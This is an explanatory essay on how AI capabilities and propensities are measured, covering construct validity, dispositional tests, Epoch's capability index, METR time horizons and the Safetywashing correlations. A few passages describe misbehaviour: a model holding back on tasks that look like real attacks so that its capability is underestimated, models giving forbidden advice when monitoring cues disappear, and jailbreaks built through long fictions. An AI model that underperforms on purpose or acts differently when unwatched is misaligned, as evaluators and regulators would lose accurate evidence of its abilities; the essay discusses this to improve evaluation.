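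Realists could appeal to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour. If researchers found the parts responsible for reasoning, they would have something real to measure. Freiesleben answers that most findings so far concern narrow matters such as the location of Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge and addition. He is right that these findings don't amount to reasoning, but an evaluator could measure something narrower, such as the ability to find one kind of software flaw. A property can also have effects before anyone understands how. By Cronbach and Meehl's own account, people had good thermometers before they had the theory that explained them. While the mechanism is unknown, the causal claim remains unproven, which is a reason for caution but not for thinking it false.

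Realists could also stop talking about capabilities until someone shows that they exist. Freiesleben calls this too restrictive, because capability words help people describe and predict what models do. That is a good reason to keep the words, but it doesn't make any particular test valid. Abstaining is sometimes sensible. A company can truthfully tell its customers that "the model solved 37 of 50 tasks" without claiming that the model has a capability. But that statement is little use to a regulator who has to decide whether the model could attack a system that was not in the test, because the regulator needs a claim that goes beyond the 50 tasks.

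A weaker realism identifies a capability with the behaviour itself. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) comes close to this view by defining capability as a stable pattern of performance over "slices", groups of test items with similar conditions. One failed item is then only an observation, which might come from ambiguous wording or a fault in the software that reads the answers. Against weak realism, Freiesleben objects that behaviours do not generally cause one another. Doing well at guessing what people believe, for example, doesn't cause a model to do well at logic puzzles. He argues that without causes, weak realism turns into the network account.

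This is his strongest answer, but it works only if a capability is just the behaviour. Two behaviours can have a common cause in the model even if neither causes the other, just as a fever and a cough can come from the same infection. A realist can say that the capability is whatever in the model produces the pattern. That is a causal claim, though not a very informative one until someone says more about the pattern and the conditions that change it.

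Freiesleben proposes that researchers begin with a theory. Before writing a test of reasoning, they should specify which tasks make up reasoning and how it relates to other abilities. He suggests starting with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence, which groups narrow tasks under broad abilities and those abilities under a general factor. Researchers then test models on the tasks and check whether the scores correlate as the theory predicts. Reasoning scores should rise with working memory, for example, and have little to do with emotional intelligence. He notes that richer networks of these relationships are easier to build for AI than for people, because the same model can take any number of tests.

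This would improve on many current benchmarks, but a mismatch does not show whether a test or the theory is wrong. Freiesleben cites studies suggesting that language models score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. Either a test is bad, or the two abilities do not go together in language models as they do in people. He would usually suspect the test first. That is reasonable while benchmarks are crude, but a researcher who always blames the test will never find out that a theory of human minds does not fit a machine. Within psychology, *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* argues for abandoning nomological networks and judging theories by how well they explain.

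Freiesleben defends correlations by arguing that causal structures, if they exist, will produce systematic correlations. They usually will, but Cronbach and Meehl note that two tests of the same construct may correlate poorly if a second attribute raises scores on one and lowers them on the other. For instance, a cautious model might do well on a test that penalises guessing and badly on one that rewards it, even though both tests measure knowledge.

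Much of Freiesleben's case is about what researchers can currently show, while Borsboom's definition is about what must be true for a test to be valid. Both can be right, because a test may be causally valid even if nobody has enough evidence to say so. An evaluator who has only correlations should report correlations.

### Capabilities and propensities as dispositions

*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest causal proposal for AI. It argues that capabilities and propensities are dispositions, stable features of a system that show in what it would do under certain conditions. A wine glass on a shelf is fragile although it isn't breaking, because it would break if someone hit it hard enough. Similarly, a model may be able to write a computer virus even if nobody ever asks it to.

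They take three commitments from the philosophy of dispositions. Something about the object and something about its surroundings must jointly cause the behaviour; dispositions must come in degrees; and it must be possible to compare two objects, even if nobody has tested them under identical conditions. They write the quantity that evaluators should estimate as:

p(v | π, θ)

This is the probability of a behaviour *v*, given the features of the situation π and the features of the system θ. Voudouris and colleagues sketch one example of a capability and one of a propensity.

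| Symbol | Meaning | Arithmetic | "Honesty" under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *v* | The behaviour of interest | Giving the correct final answer | Giving advice that the rules forbid |
| π | Features of the situation that may cause it | Number of steps, length of the numbers, difficulty of carrying | Moral justification, urgency or vulnerability of the user, signs of monitoring |
| θ | Hidden features of the system that affect it | Whatever in the model affects its arithmetic | Whatever in the model affects its willingness |
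| *p* | Probability of the behaviour | Chance of a correct answer | Chance of giving the advice |

The same formula applies to capabilities and propensities. For a capability, π contains the demands on the system's skill, while for a propensity it contains incentives and cues. The evaluator keeps the system fixed and changes the situation, just as an engineer might hit identical glasses with increasing force.

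Measuring a disposition takes three steps:

1. Propose which features of the situation affect the behaviour.
2. Find a way to measure those features without looking at how the system performs.
3. Vary them systematically and record how the probability of the behaviour changes.

The second step prevents a circular argument. Evaluators can count the digits in a sum before a model attempts it. But if they call a question hard because models get it wrong, they cannot use its difficulty to explain the wrong answers. Voudouris and colleagues make this objection to many uses of item response models, which estimate difficulty from right and wrong answers.

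The evaluator first has to say which system the result is about. A model may be able to give dangerous instructions even if a filter stops them from reaching the user. Evaluators might want to test either the model or the filtered product, but they can't assume that a result for one holds for the other.

For arithmetic, the result would be a curve or surface showing how accuracy changes with the demands. Accuracy might fall sharply after a certain number of steps or decline gradually as the numbers get longer. An evaluator who wanted one figure could report the largest number of steps at which the model still usually succeeds. For the propensity, the curve would show how the chance of forbidden advice changes as the user becomes more desperate or the signs of monitoring disappear. That chance might both rise and fall along the curve, because an incentive can have opposite effects at different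 strengths.

Voudouris and colleagues did not run either test, so neither sketch has results. The honesty example is also mislabelled, which a careful causal design does not prevent. The proposed test would measure willingness to give forbidden advice. A model that gives accurate instructions for something forbidden is breaking a rule but not lying, and a model that openly refuses is also being honest. To measure honesty, *v* would have to be something like stating what the model has reason to believe is false.

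### Why averages and attacks fall short

Voudouris and colleagues compare a benchmark average to a temperature reading taken by someone who knows nothing about how liquids expand. This person dips eight things into a cup of tea, including tubes of unknown liquid, a piece of chocolate and two people's hands. In five cases the liquid passes a mark, the chocolate melts or the person flinches, so the tea's temperature is recorded as 62.5%. Hotter tea would tend to score higher, but the score depends on which objects were used and can't be used to predict the result for a different set.

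They make the same complaint about a score of 62.5% on MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems. The average does not show which features of the problems make them difficult for the model. It may also reflect the wording of the instructions, the answer format or problems that appeared in the training data. They cite a review of 445 language model benchmarks in which nearly half had contested or undefined targets, and fewer than one in six used statistical tests to support their comparisons.

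The criticism is too strong for one common purpose. If a hospital tests a chatbot on a random sample of the questions its nurses ask, the chatbot's average score estimates how often it will answer such questions correctly. The hospital doesn't need a theory of difficulty for this as long as the questions and the chatbot stay much the same. It does need one to predict how the chatbot will do on a new ward, and a regulator needs one to assess attacks that are too dangerous to test.

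Red-teaming also fails as a measurement, but because testers look for the prompts most likely to produce bad behaviour, and so learn about only a small and deliberately unusual part of the range of situations. Suppose one model gives forbidden advice in 5% of ordinary conversations and another gives it only when a tester builds an elaborate fiction over fifty messages. A report that testers "broke" both models would hide a large difference in propensity. One successful attack does prove that the behaviour is possible, which is all a developer needs to know to fix that weakness. However, it does not show how likely the behaviour is, and a failed attack does not show that the model is safe.

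Voudouris and colleagues extend the complaint to uplift studies, in which people try to do something dangerous with an AI system's help. The outcome depends on the people's skills, motivation and teamwork as well as on the system. A regulator can learn from such a study what a particular group could achieve with the model, which may be what the regulator wants to know. But evaluators cannot attribute the whole result to the model.

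For dangerous tasks, Voudouris and colleagues suggest varying the same features in harmless tasks and extrapolating, much as engineers estimate a material's strength without pushing it to catastrophic failure. They say the primary scientific challenge is finding features that harmless and dangerous tasks share. If an evaluator picks the wrong features, the extrapolation may look precise but be badly wrong.

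### Two models that score 70%

An invented example shows what an average can hide. A hacking test has 50 short tasks with 4 steps each and 50 long tasks with 16 steps each. Two models each attempt every task twice, so each model's percentage for short or long tasks is based on 100 attempts.

| Model | Short tasks | Long tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| B | 75% | 65% | 70% |

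By the average, the two models are equally capable. But Model A never fails a short task, while Model B is much better at long ones. Their equality depends entirely on the choice to include as many short tasks as long ones. If *s* is the share of short tasks, the expected scores are:

Model A: 40 + 60*s*

Model B: 65 + 10*s*

With 90% short tasks, A scores 94% and B scores 74%. With 10% short tasks, A scores 46% and B scores 66%. The choice of task mix therefore determines which model scores higher, even though neither model has changed.

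Splitting the score in two helps, but two points do not show the shape of a curve. Suppose the evaluators also write versions of the tasks with 2, 8 and 32 steps, keeping everything else as similar as they can.

| Steps | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 76% |
| 4 | 100% | 75% |
| 8 | 90% | 72% |
| 16 | 40% | 65% |
| 32 | 2% | 50% |

The curve shows that Model A breaks down somewhere between 8 and 16 steps. Evaluators can also use it to test whether Model B has the same small chance of a fatal mistake at every step. If it did, its 75% success rate at 4 steps would imply 0.75⁴, or about 32%, at 16 steps, but it actually succeeds 65% of the time. Most of its failures therefore probably come from something that affects short and long tasks alike, such as misreading the instructions. If so, a better prompt could make Model B considerably more dangerous at every length, which evaluators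 could not tell from the average.

Extrapolation is still risky. In a 32-step attack, Model B would succeed half the time and Model A almost never, yet an evaluator who could safely test only up to 8 steps would see Model A ahead on every task and might conclude that it was the bigger threat. A response curve helps evaluators predict results between the points they have tested, but it can mislead them about a region where the model starts to fail for a new reason.

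### Who decides what counts as a cause?

The example assumes that length makes the tasks hard, which may be wrong. In the original set of 100 tasks, all the short ones might use Python, a common programming language, while 30 of the 50 long ones use an old language that Model A handles poorly. If the model solves every Python task and none of the others, it gets 100% on the short tasks and 20 out of 50, or 40%, on the long ones. These are the same scores as before, but length has no effect. To find the real cause, the evaluators would have to write short tasks in the old language and long tasks in Python.

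They would do that only if someone thought the language might matter. Voudouris and colleagues admit that no mature theory exists of what makes problems difficult for language models or what leads the models to deceive. They suggest borrowing hypotheses from psychology, behavioural economics and computer science, then revising them as results come in. Early thermometer makers made progress even though their theories of heat were wrong. In practice, the evaluator decides which features to try first, and the experiments show which ones matter.

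Experiments can correct a bad guess, but they can't supply a cause that nobody has proposed. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) studies models that handle images as well as text, and its method makes this limit clear. The researchers declare the prerequisites of a task, then control them:

Cap(X; a) = P(X = 1 | do(A = a))

This is the model's chance of succeeding at task X when the researchers set the task's prerequisites A to a state *a*. The word "do" means they set the state rather than just observe it. They measure natural capability by giving no help, intrinsic capability by supplying correct prerequisites, and resilience by supplying false ones.

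Suppose a model has to say how much taller one bar in a chart is than another, and the declared prerequisite is reading the two heights. The model succeeds 50% of the time alone and 80% of the time when the researchers give it the correct heights. The 30-point increase is good evidence that misreading the chart causes many of its failures. But the model still fails 20% of the time with the correct heights. Those failures could come from subtraction, unclear wording or something else, and the researchers will not know which until they declare and test another prerequisite.

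Testing many possible causes is also expensive. Five features at four levels each give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, and 20 attempts at each makes 20,480 attempts. That many attempts is easy to run on arithmetic problems, but on hacking tasks that cost $10 per attempt, it would cost about $205,000 for one model, and the developer may release a new model before the evaluators finish. They can save money by testing fewer combinations, but they then have to assume that some features do not interact.

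Some features are also hard to classify as demands or incentives. Suppose a model's success rate falls as hacking tasks get more complicated. The model may lack the skill for the complicated tasks, or it may recognise that they look like real attacks and stop trying. Both explanations would produce the same curve, but only the first would mean that the model had reached the limit of its capability. Evaluators could check by making harmless tasks equally complicated, or by making simple tasks look more dangerous. If the model fails only when the task looks dangerous, the failures reflect a propensity to hold back, and the evaluators' estimate of its capability is too low.

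Deciding whether a feature belongs to the construct is harder, because even conclusive experiments can show only that it affects the score. Messick gives the example of a mathematics test on which pupils have to explain their reasoning, so skill at communicating may raise their scores. In a test of mathematical knowledge, that effect is a source of error. But the US National Council of Teachers of Mathematics had set standards for a broader construct called "mathematical power", which includes communication, so in a test of that construct the same effect is part of what the test should measure.

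An evaluator of cyber capability faces the same choice about whether to count the ability to trick an employee into revealing a password. Experiments could establish that this ability makes a model's attacks succeed more often, but a company that wants to find flaws in its software might exclude it, while a bank that wants to know whether criminals could get into its accounts would have good reason to include it. Maclaurin and Sterelny face a similar difficulty in their search for natural units of biodiversity. But the bank and the company cannot settle by definition whether a higher score on either test comes from the ability they have chosen to measure.

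## When a score measures an amount

Suppose the bank's experiments show that greater hacking skill does cause higher scores on its hacking test. The bank may still not know how much more skilled one model is than another. If three models solve 20%, 40% and 60% of the tasks, their order is clear. But the gap between 40% and 60% may reflect a much bigger difference in skill than the gap between 20% and 40%, because a model that has solved the easy tasks has only hard ones left. Borsboom's conditions for validity require differences in skill to cause differences in the score, but they don't require equal differences in skill to change the score by equal amounts.

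### Order, intervals and ratios

On an ordinal scale, such as places on a leaderboard, the numbers give only an order. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences in number stand for equal differences in the property, so a rise from 10°C to 20°C is the same amount of warming as a rise from 20°C to 30°C. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so one amount can be described as a multiple of another. For example, a training run that uses 200 kWh of electricity uses twice as much as a 100 kWh run. 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because the Celsius scale has no true zero.

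Perrier lists the changes that leave each kind of scale intact. Ordinal scales allow any increasing function, so 1, 2, 3 can become 1, 10, 1,000. Interval scales allow only *ax* + *b* with *a* above zero, as when Celsius is converted to Fahrenheit, and ratio scales allow only multiplication by a positive constant. A scale supports a claim about amounts only if its allowed changes can't alter whether the claim is true. An ordinal scale can't support "The third model improved more than the second did", because that claim is false of 1, 2, 3 and true of 1, 10, 1,000.

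People often make such claims about AI. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, complained that they plot benchmark scores over time and look for speed-ups, although most scores have no natural units. Lewis (2026) develops the complaint at length in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. He accepts that a benchmark percentage is a ratio scale for counting solved tasks, but turning it into an amount of capability takes two more steps, from the score to whatever the test measures, and from that to what people care about. Someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional sprinter, but that doesn't make them half as good at football. Even if both links are loose, a higher score will usually still mean more capability. For equal differences in score to mean equal differences in capability, both links have to be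 almost lawlike.

### Epoch's index

The most ambitious attempt at an interval scale is probably the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. It combines many benchmarks into one number per model, using a formula set out in Epoch AI's *Methodology*:

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*))

- *C* is the model's capability, which is the number Epoch publishes.
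- *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale.
- α is the benchmark's slope, or how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty.
- σ is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1.

A model whose capability *C* equals a benchmark's difficulty *D* should score 50%. Epoch collects the scores of many models on many benchmarks and estimates every *C*, *D* and α together. The formula uses only differences between *C* and *D*, so it doesn't set a zero or a unit. Epoch therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places the other models relative to those two. This is a harmless convention, like the choice of zero and degree on the Celsius scale.

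The choice of a logistic curve matters more. With a slope of 1, scores of 27%, 50%, 73% and 88% lie one unit of capability apart, so the step from 73% to 88% counts as much as the step from 27% to 50%, although it is 15 points rather than 23. If Epoch had assumed a straight line, the later step would count only about two-thirds as much. It is hard to choose between the two from the scores alone. Lewis notes that the paper behind the index tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted about as well as the logistic curve (R² of 0.8683 for the line and 0.8641 for the curve).

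Some rescalings fit exactly as well, and a little algebra shows why. Let *x* = e^*C* and *y* = e^*D*. Then

σ(α(*C* − *D*)) = *x*^α ÷ (*x*^α + *y*^α)

Both sides predict the same score for every model on every benchmark, so no benchmark result could favour *C* over *x*. But if *C* goes through 1, 2, 3 and 4, *x* goes through 2.7, 7.4, 20 and 55. From the same data, an analyst using *C* would report steady progress and an analyst using *x* would report explosive growth. The data determine the order of the models, but they determine the spacing only after someone has chosen a curve and a way to write it.

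A point on the index also has no constant meaning across benchmarks. Epoch gives the example of two with the same difficulty and different slopes:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

A ten-point increase in the index multiplies the odds of success by about 2.2 on WeirdML (e^0.8) and about 8.2 on ARC-AGI (e^2.1). If every benchmark had the same slope, ten points would multiply the odds by the same factor on all of them, and the index would have a real unit. Lewis accepts this but points out that it would be a unit of ability to answer benchmark questions, which need not be proportional to anything else.

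Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that its scale is linear and that a jump from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about may not be linear in index points. The claim about impressiveness can be checked, and an early result went against it. According to Lewis, the researchers behind the index estimated that the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was perhaps twice the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but many people had found the later advance less impressive. The researchers suggested that they had too little data on the older models, or that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had dulled people's reactions. Lewis thinks the scale was never linear in impressiveness.

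He also concedes that the index correlates at about 0.97 with the models' rank order, so the broad upward trend would look much the same under any sensible curve. The curve matters more for finer questions, such as whether one release was a bigger advance than another.

### METR's time horizons

METR took a different route and measured difficulty in minutes. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts that it will succeed half the time, where "length" means how long a human expert needs. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses, it isn't how long the model can work alone. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The formula is:

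P(success) = σ(α(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the model's horizon, and α is how sharply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50% chance of success. This is Epoch's formula with log *h* in place of capability and log *t* in place of difficulty.

| | Epoch's index | METR's time horizon |
|---|---|---|
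| Strength of the model | *C* | log *h* |
| Difficulty | *D*, estimated from models' scores | log *t*, from timing people or expert estimates |
| Slope | One for each benchmark | One for each model |
| Published figure | *C* | *h* |

As the last row shows, Epoch's chart tends to be a fairly straight line and METR's a steep curve because Epoch publishes the quantity inside the formula, while METR publishes the exponential of that quantity. When Epoch launched the index, it found that 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon.

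METR has an advantage in the second row because it determines a task's difficulty without looking at how AI models perform on it, as Voudouris and colleagues require of anyone measuring a disposition. Minutes also have a true zero, so "this model can do tasks twice as long" is a meaningful claim about tasks. It does not necessarily mean that the model is twice as capable. Lewis's best example is two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of 719 minutes.

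| Reading | All progress up to Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 293 | 426 |
| Doublings, counted from one minute | 8.2 | 1.3 |

If capability is proportional to minutes, one upgrade was a bigger advance than everything from the dawn of computing to Opus 4.5. If it is proportional to the logarithm, the upgrade was worth log₂(719 ÷ 293), or about 1.3 doublings, after about eight since the one-minute mark. (The logarithmic reading needs some starting point, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.)

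Lewis finds the linear reading absurd. That isn't quite an argument, since whenever a quantity more than doubles, the latest gain is larger than all the earlier gains combined. A saver whose money grows from $293 to $719 in a year has gained more that year than in all earlier years, and nobody finds that strange. But Lewis can reply that people don't think of ability this way elsewhere. If they did, they would have to say that a child who goes from times tables to a maths doctorate gets many orders of magnitude better at maths.

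He also suggests why the horizon grows exponentially. If the time a person needs grows exponentially with a task's difficulty, then steady gains in a model's ability will show up as exponential gains in its horizon. The curve would then reflect how people slow down on hard tasks as much as how AI improves. There is decent evidence for this, since psychologists usually find that completion times are roughly lognormal. METR also found that its own engineers were about ten times faster than outside contractors at tasks from METR's codebase, so a task that takes a contractor two hours might take an engineer 12 minutes.

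The logarithmic reading is also questionable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI was nearly flat for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long and rose almost linearly elsewhere. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Fithian's measure of difficulty comes from a statistical model with its own assumptions, so it isn't the true scale either, but anyone who treats each doubling of human time as an equal step has to explain the flat stretch.

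### How firm are the horizons?

The figure of 719 minutes also depends on choices in the analysis. In March, METR (2026) refitted the data with a range of reasonable curves, and Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5. Better performance could also lower the estimated horizon. When METR changed the results to show Opus 4.6 succeeding at every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the curve and move its midpoint toward longer tasks.

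METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. When it used only its private tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 431 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a few public ones. Most models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%. If Opus 4.5 stayed near 293 minutes, the upgrade to Opus 4.6 would add about 138 minutes, less than half of all earlier progress, and the oddity in Lewis's example would disappear. Lewis acknowledges that the uncertainty is very large at this end of the scale.

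Trends in time horizons are more reliable than individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too, and the factor cancels when one horizon is divided by another. It would not cancel if METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data.

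### Did AI speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI reports that the top score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The rate for models without reasoning was 6 points a year. METR's trend also steepened in 2024. Lewis suspects that both trends steepened because the test material changed. If so, the simultaneous change in two separate measures is weaker evidence of a real acceleration than it seems.

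METR combines several sets of tasks. The easiest quarter are short single actions, and most of the rest are longer projects. If a project is a chain of actions that must all succeed, a small improvement in each action produces a large one in the project. For instance, a model that goes from 90% to 95% on single actions goes from 35% (0.9¹⁰) to 60% (0.95¹⁰) on a chain of ten. A model that improved at a constant rate would therefore seem to improve faster when it reached the longer tasks. Lewis finds that the trend bends at about the point where models have solved the easiest quarter.

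Epoch's benchmarks changed in a similar way. Many new ones appeared from 2024, mostly on maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, and Lewis estimates that their slopes are on average about 1.5 times steeper than those of older benchmarks. Epoch's formula gives each benchmark its own slope, but this corrects for the difference only if every benchmark follows the same logistic shape, and Lewis doubts that they do. The new benchmarks may also have tilted the index towards what reasoning models do best.

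This explanation is plausible but has only moderate support. Lewis notes that WeirdML, a single benchmark with a shallow slope, showed no acceleration, as his account predicts. But he says the pattern would look the same if AI progress really had sped up and the newer benchmarks had measured it more sharply. Refitting the index using only benchmarks older than the models they score would be a useful check.

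Neither Epoch nor METR seems to have answered the essay directly. A commenter beneath it wrote that "basically everyone who works on the metrics" agrees with Lewis, which is weak evidence of what either organisation thinks. Epoch says in its FAQ that relative changes in slope do indicate faster or slower progress. METR argues on its time-horizon page that an exponential fits its data far better than a straight line or a hyperbola. That fit supports describing the growth in minutes as exponential, but it can't show that minutes are the right measure of capability, because the same growth is a straight line when measured in doublings.

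### Horizons beyond 16 hours

By the spring of 2026, METR's original approach no longer worked well for the strongest models. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually passes. In January, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. In February, METR (2026) reported that even the larger collection was nearly saturated. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66. That range covers 3.7 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the four-month doubling time METR had found.

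In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and its page listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the models without an estimate. Above 16 hours, time horizons no longer reliably distinguished between the strongest models.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a new version on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new version includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. The results were much weaker on work that calls for judgement. METR's researchers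 found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The longer tasks make it possible to measure the strongest models again, but the lengths of these tasks are less certain. In its March analysis, METR judged that 80% of its estimated task lengths were within a factor of four of the true length. A task estimated at 40 hours might therefore take 10 hours or 160. If two models attempt the same tasks, a wrong estimate moves both horizons in the same direction, so the models may be ranked correctly even when their horizons in hours are badly wrong.

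### Two metrics, opposite gaps

The choice of scale also affects whether weaker developers seem to be catching up. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer with a fixed budget to a frontier developer whose spending on computing power grows exponentially. Better chips and algorithms raise both developers' "effective compute", the computing power they would have needed to get the same results without those improvements, but the frontier developer's grows faster.

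Let P(*E*) be the performance that a model reaches with effective compute *E*. Performance must never fall as *E* rises, and the function must be smooth enough to have a derivative. The two developers start with the same amount, *E*₀, and after *t* years have *a*^*t* *E*₀ and *b*^*t* *E*₀, where *b* > *a* > 1. Fogelson and colleagues call a metric "meek" if the gap between them eventually vanishes for any such *a* and *b*:

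P(*b*^*t* *E*₀) − P(*a*^*t* *E*₀) → 0 as *t* → ∞

Otherwise they call it "mighty". They prove that every metric with an upper limit is meek, because both developers approach the same ceiling. A metric without a limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log *E*, provided its growth is regular enough. If P = log *E*, the gap is *t*(log *b* − log *a*), which grows forever. If P = log log *E*, the gap settles at the constant log(log *b* ÷ log *a*), so even this very slow-growing metric is mighty.

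They illustrate the result with METR's earlier trend, in which horizons double every seven months. Both developers start level at the release of GPT-4, and the one with the fixed budget then moves along the trend at 55% of the frontier's speed. Their published constants give these figures:

| Years after GPT-4 | Frontier horizon | Fixed-budget horizon | Frontier success on 1-hour tasks | Fixed-budget success on 1-hour tasks |
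|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 hours | 1.3 hours | 89% | 56% |
| 8 | 1,325 hours | 18 hours | 99.8% | 92% |
| 12 | About 154,000 hours | 248 hours | Nearly 100% | 99% |

The gap grows from 10 hours to more than 150,000 when measured by horizons, but shrinks from 33 percentage points to less than 1 when measured by success on one-hour tasks. Both columns come from the same two developers and the same curve. The figures are an illustration, not a forecast. A "meek" gap can also take a long time to close, and this one starts at zero and widens for several years before it shrinks.

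Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who would reasonably care about different measures. One checks an agent's code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes between checks, so the cheaper model will eventually be good enough. The other wants to hand over the longest possible project and will always prefer the frontier model. A similar difference arises in safety. The share of tests in which a model misbehaves can't exceed 100%, but the harm from each incident may grow as models become more capable. If the rate halves every year while the harm per incident triples, expected harm rises by 50% a year even as the safety score improves.

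The framework makes two assumptions that matter for policy. It assumes that frontier spending keeps growing fast enough and that improvements in hardware and algorithms keep reaching everyone. If companies keep more of their advances secret, convergence will take longer. The framework also doesn't cover contests in which the best model wins everything, because even a tiny lead is enough to win them.

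### Which decisions need more than order?

Even when a metric is causally valid, so that greater capability reliably causes higher scores, an evaluator still has to choose a zero and a unit, and decide whether to report hours, doublings or success on one-hour tasks. Stakeholders can reasonably decide which of these to report, because the choice depends on what they want the model for. But their agreement can't make each index point an equal step in capability. To claim that, an evaluator needs evidence that equal differences in points have equal effects on something beyond the index.

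Many decisions don't need equal steps. Suppose a regulator requires extra safeguards for every model that scores above GPT-5 on Epoch's index. If Epoch published e^*C* instead of *C*, the threshold would change along with the scores, and the rule would cover the same models. Any ranking of the models would also stay the same. Fogelson and colleagues note that for some dangers, such as reliably guiding a novice through key steps towards a biological weapon, most of the harm may come once a model passes a fixed level. The regulator then needs to know whether a model has passed that level, and how far past it is matters much less.

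A threshold still has to be set at the right level, and the measurement has to be precise enough near it. If a rule takes effect at a measured horizon of 40 hours, an error of a factor of 2.3 in either direction means the true horizon could be as low as 17 hours or as high as 92.

Anthropic's research threshold has two tests, which need different kinds of scale. The first is whether AI could replace the company's researchers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. Money has a true zero, so the factor is meaningful, even if it is hard to judge whether AI could replace them. The second is whether the pace of progress has doubled. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the baseline as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Comparing rates at different levels of capability requires a scale with equal intervals.

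EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR's main estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration came from AECI, an index of Anthropic's benchmark scores. Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 140, 144 and 152 on such an index. Measured in points, the yearly gain has doubled, from 4 to 8. But if every 5 points double the time horizon, and the first model's horizon is 60 minutes, the next two have horizons of about 104 and 317 minutes, so the yearly gain has risen almost fivefold. Both measures rank the models in the same order, so the ranking alone isn't enough to tell which figure is right.

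One way to compare speeds using only the models' ranking is to time two developers over the same stretch. If one took 24 months to get from the level of GPT-4 to the level of GPT-5 and another took 12, the second was twice as fast over that stretch on any scale that ranks the models correctly. Anthropic can't use this method to compare its current speed with its past speed, because its newest models are moving through capability levels that its older ones never reached.

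## Testing whether a metric tracks what causes harm

An index with equal steps could still measure something that has little to do with harm. A metric is useful for safety only if differences in the property it measures change both the score, as causal validity requires, and how much harm the system is likely to do. Researchers can check these two causal links in several ways, but none covers every step from a test score to a real disaster.

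### Is it just general capability?

The easiest check is whether a simpler explanation predicts the scores equally well. For most AI tests, the obvious candidate is general capability, since larger and newer models tend to do better at almost everything. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared safety benchmarks with general capability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on twelve ordinary capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics and common sense, and put the benchmarks on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmark scores that varied most across the models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, so they used it as each model's capability score.

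Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0 means no relationship, and −100% means the reverse order. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, which gives a sense of what a high figure is. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low. In this selection of their results, a higher score always means a safer model:

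| Benchmark | What a high score should mean | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising what is morally acceptable | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common falsehoods | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting attacks written by people | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's view | −66.8% |
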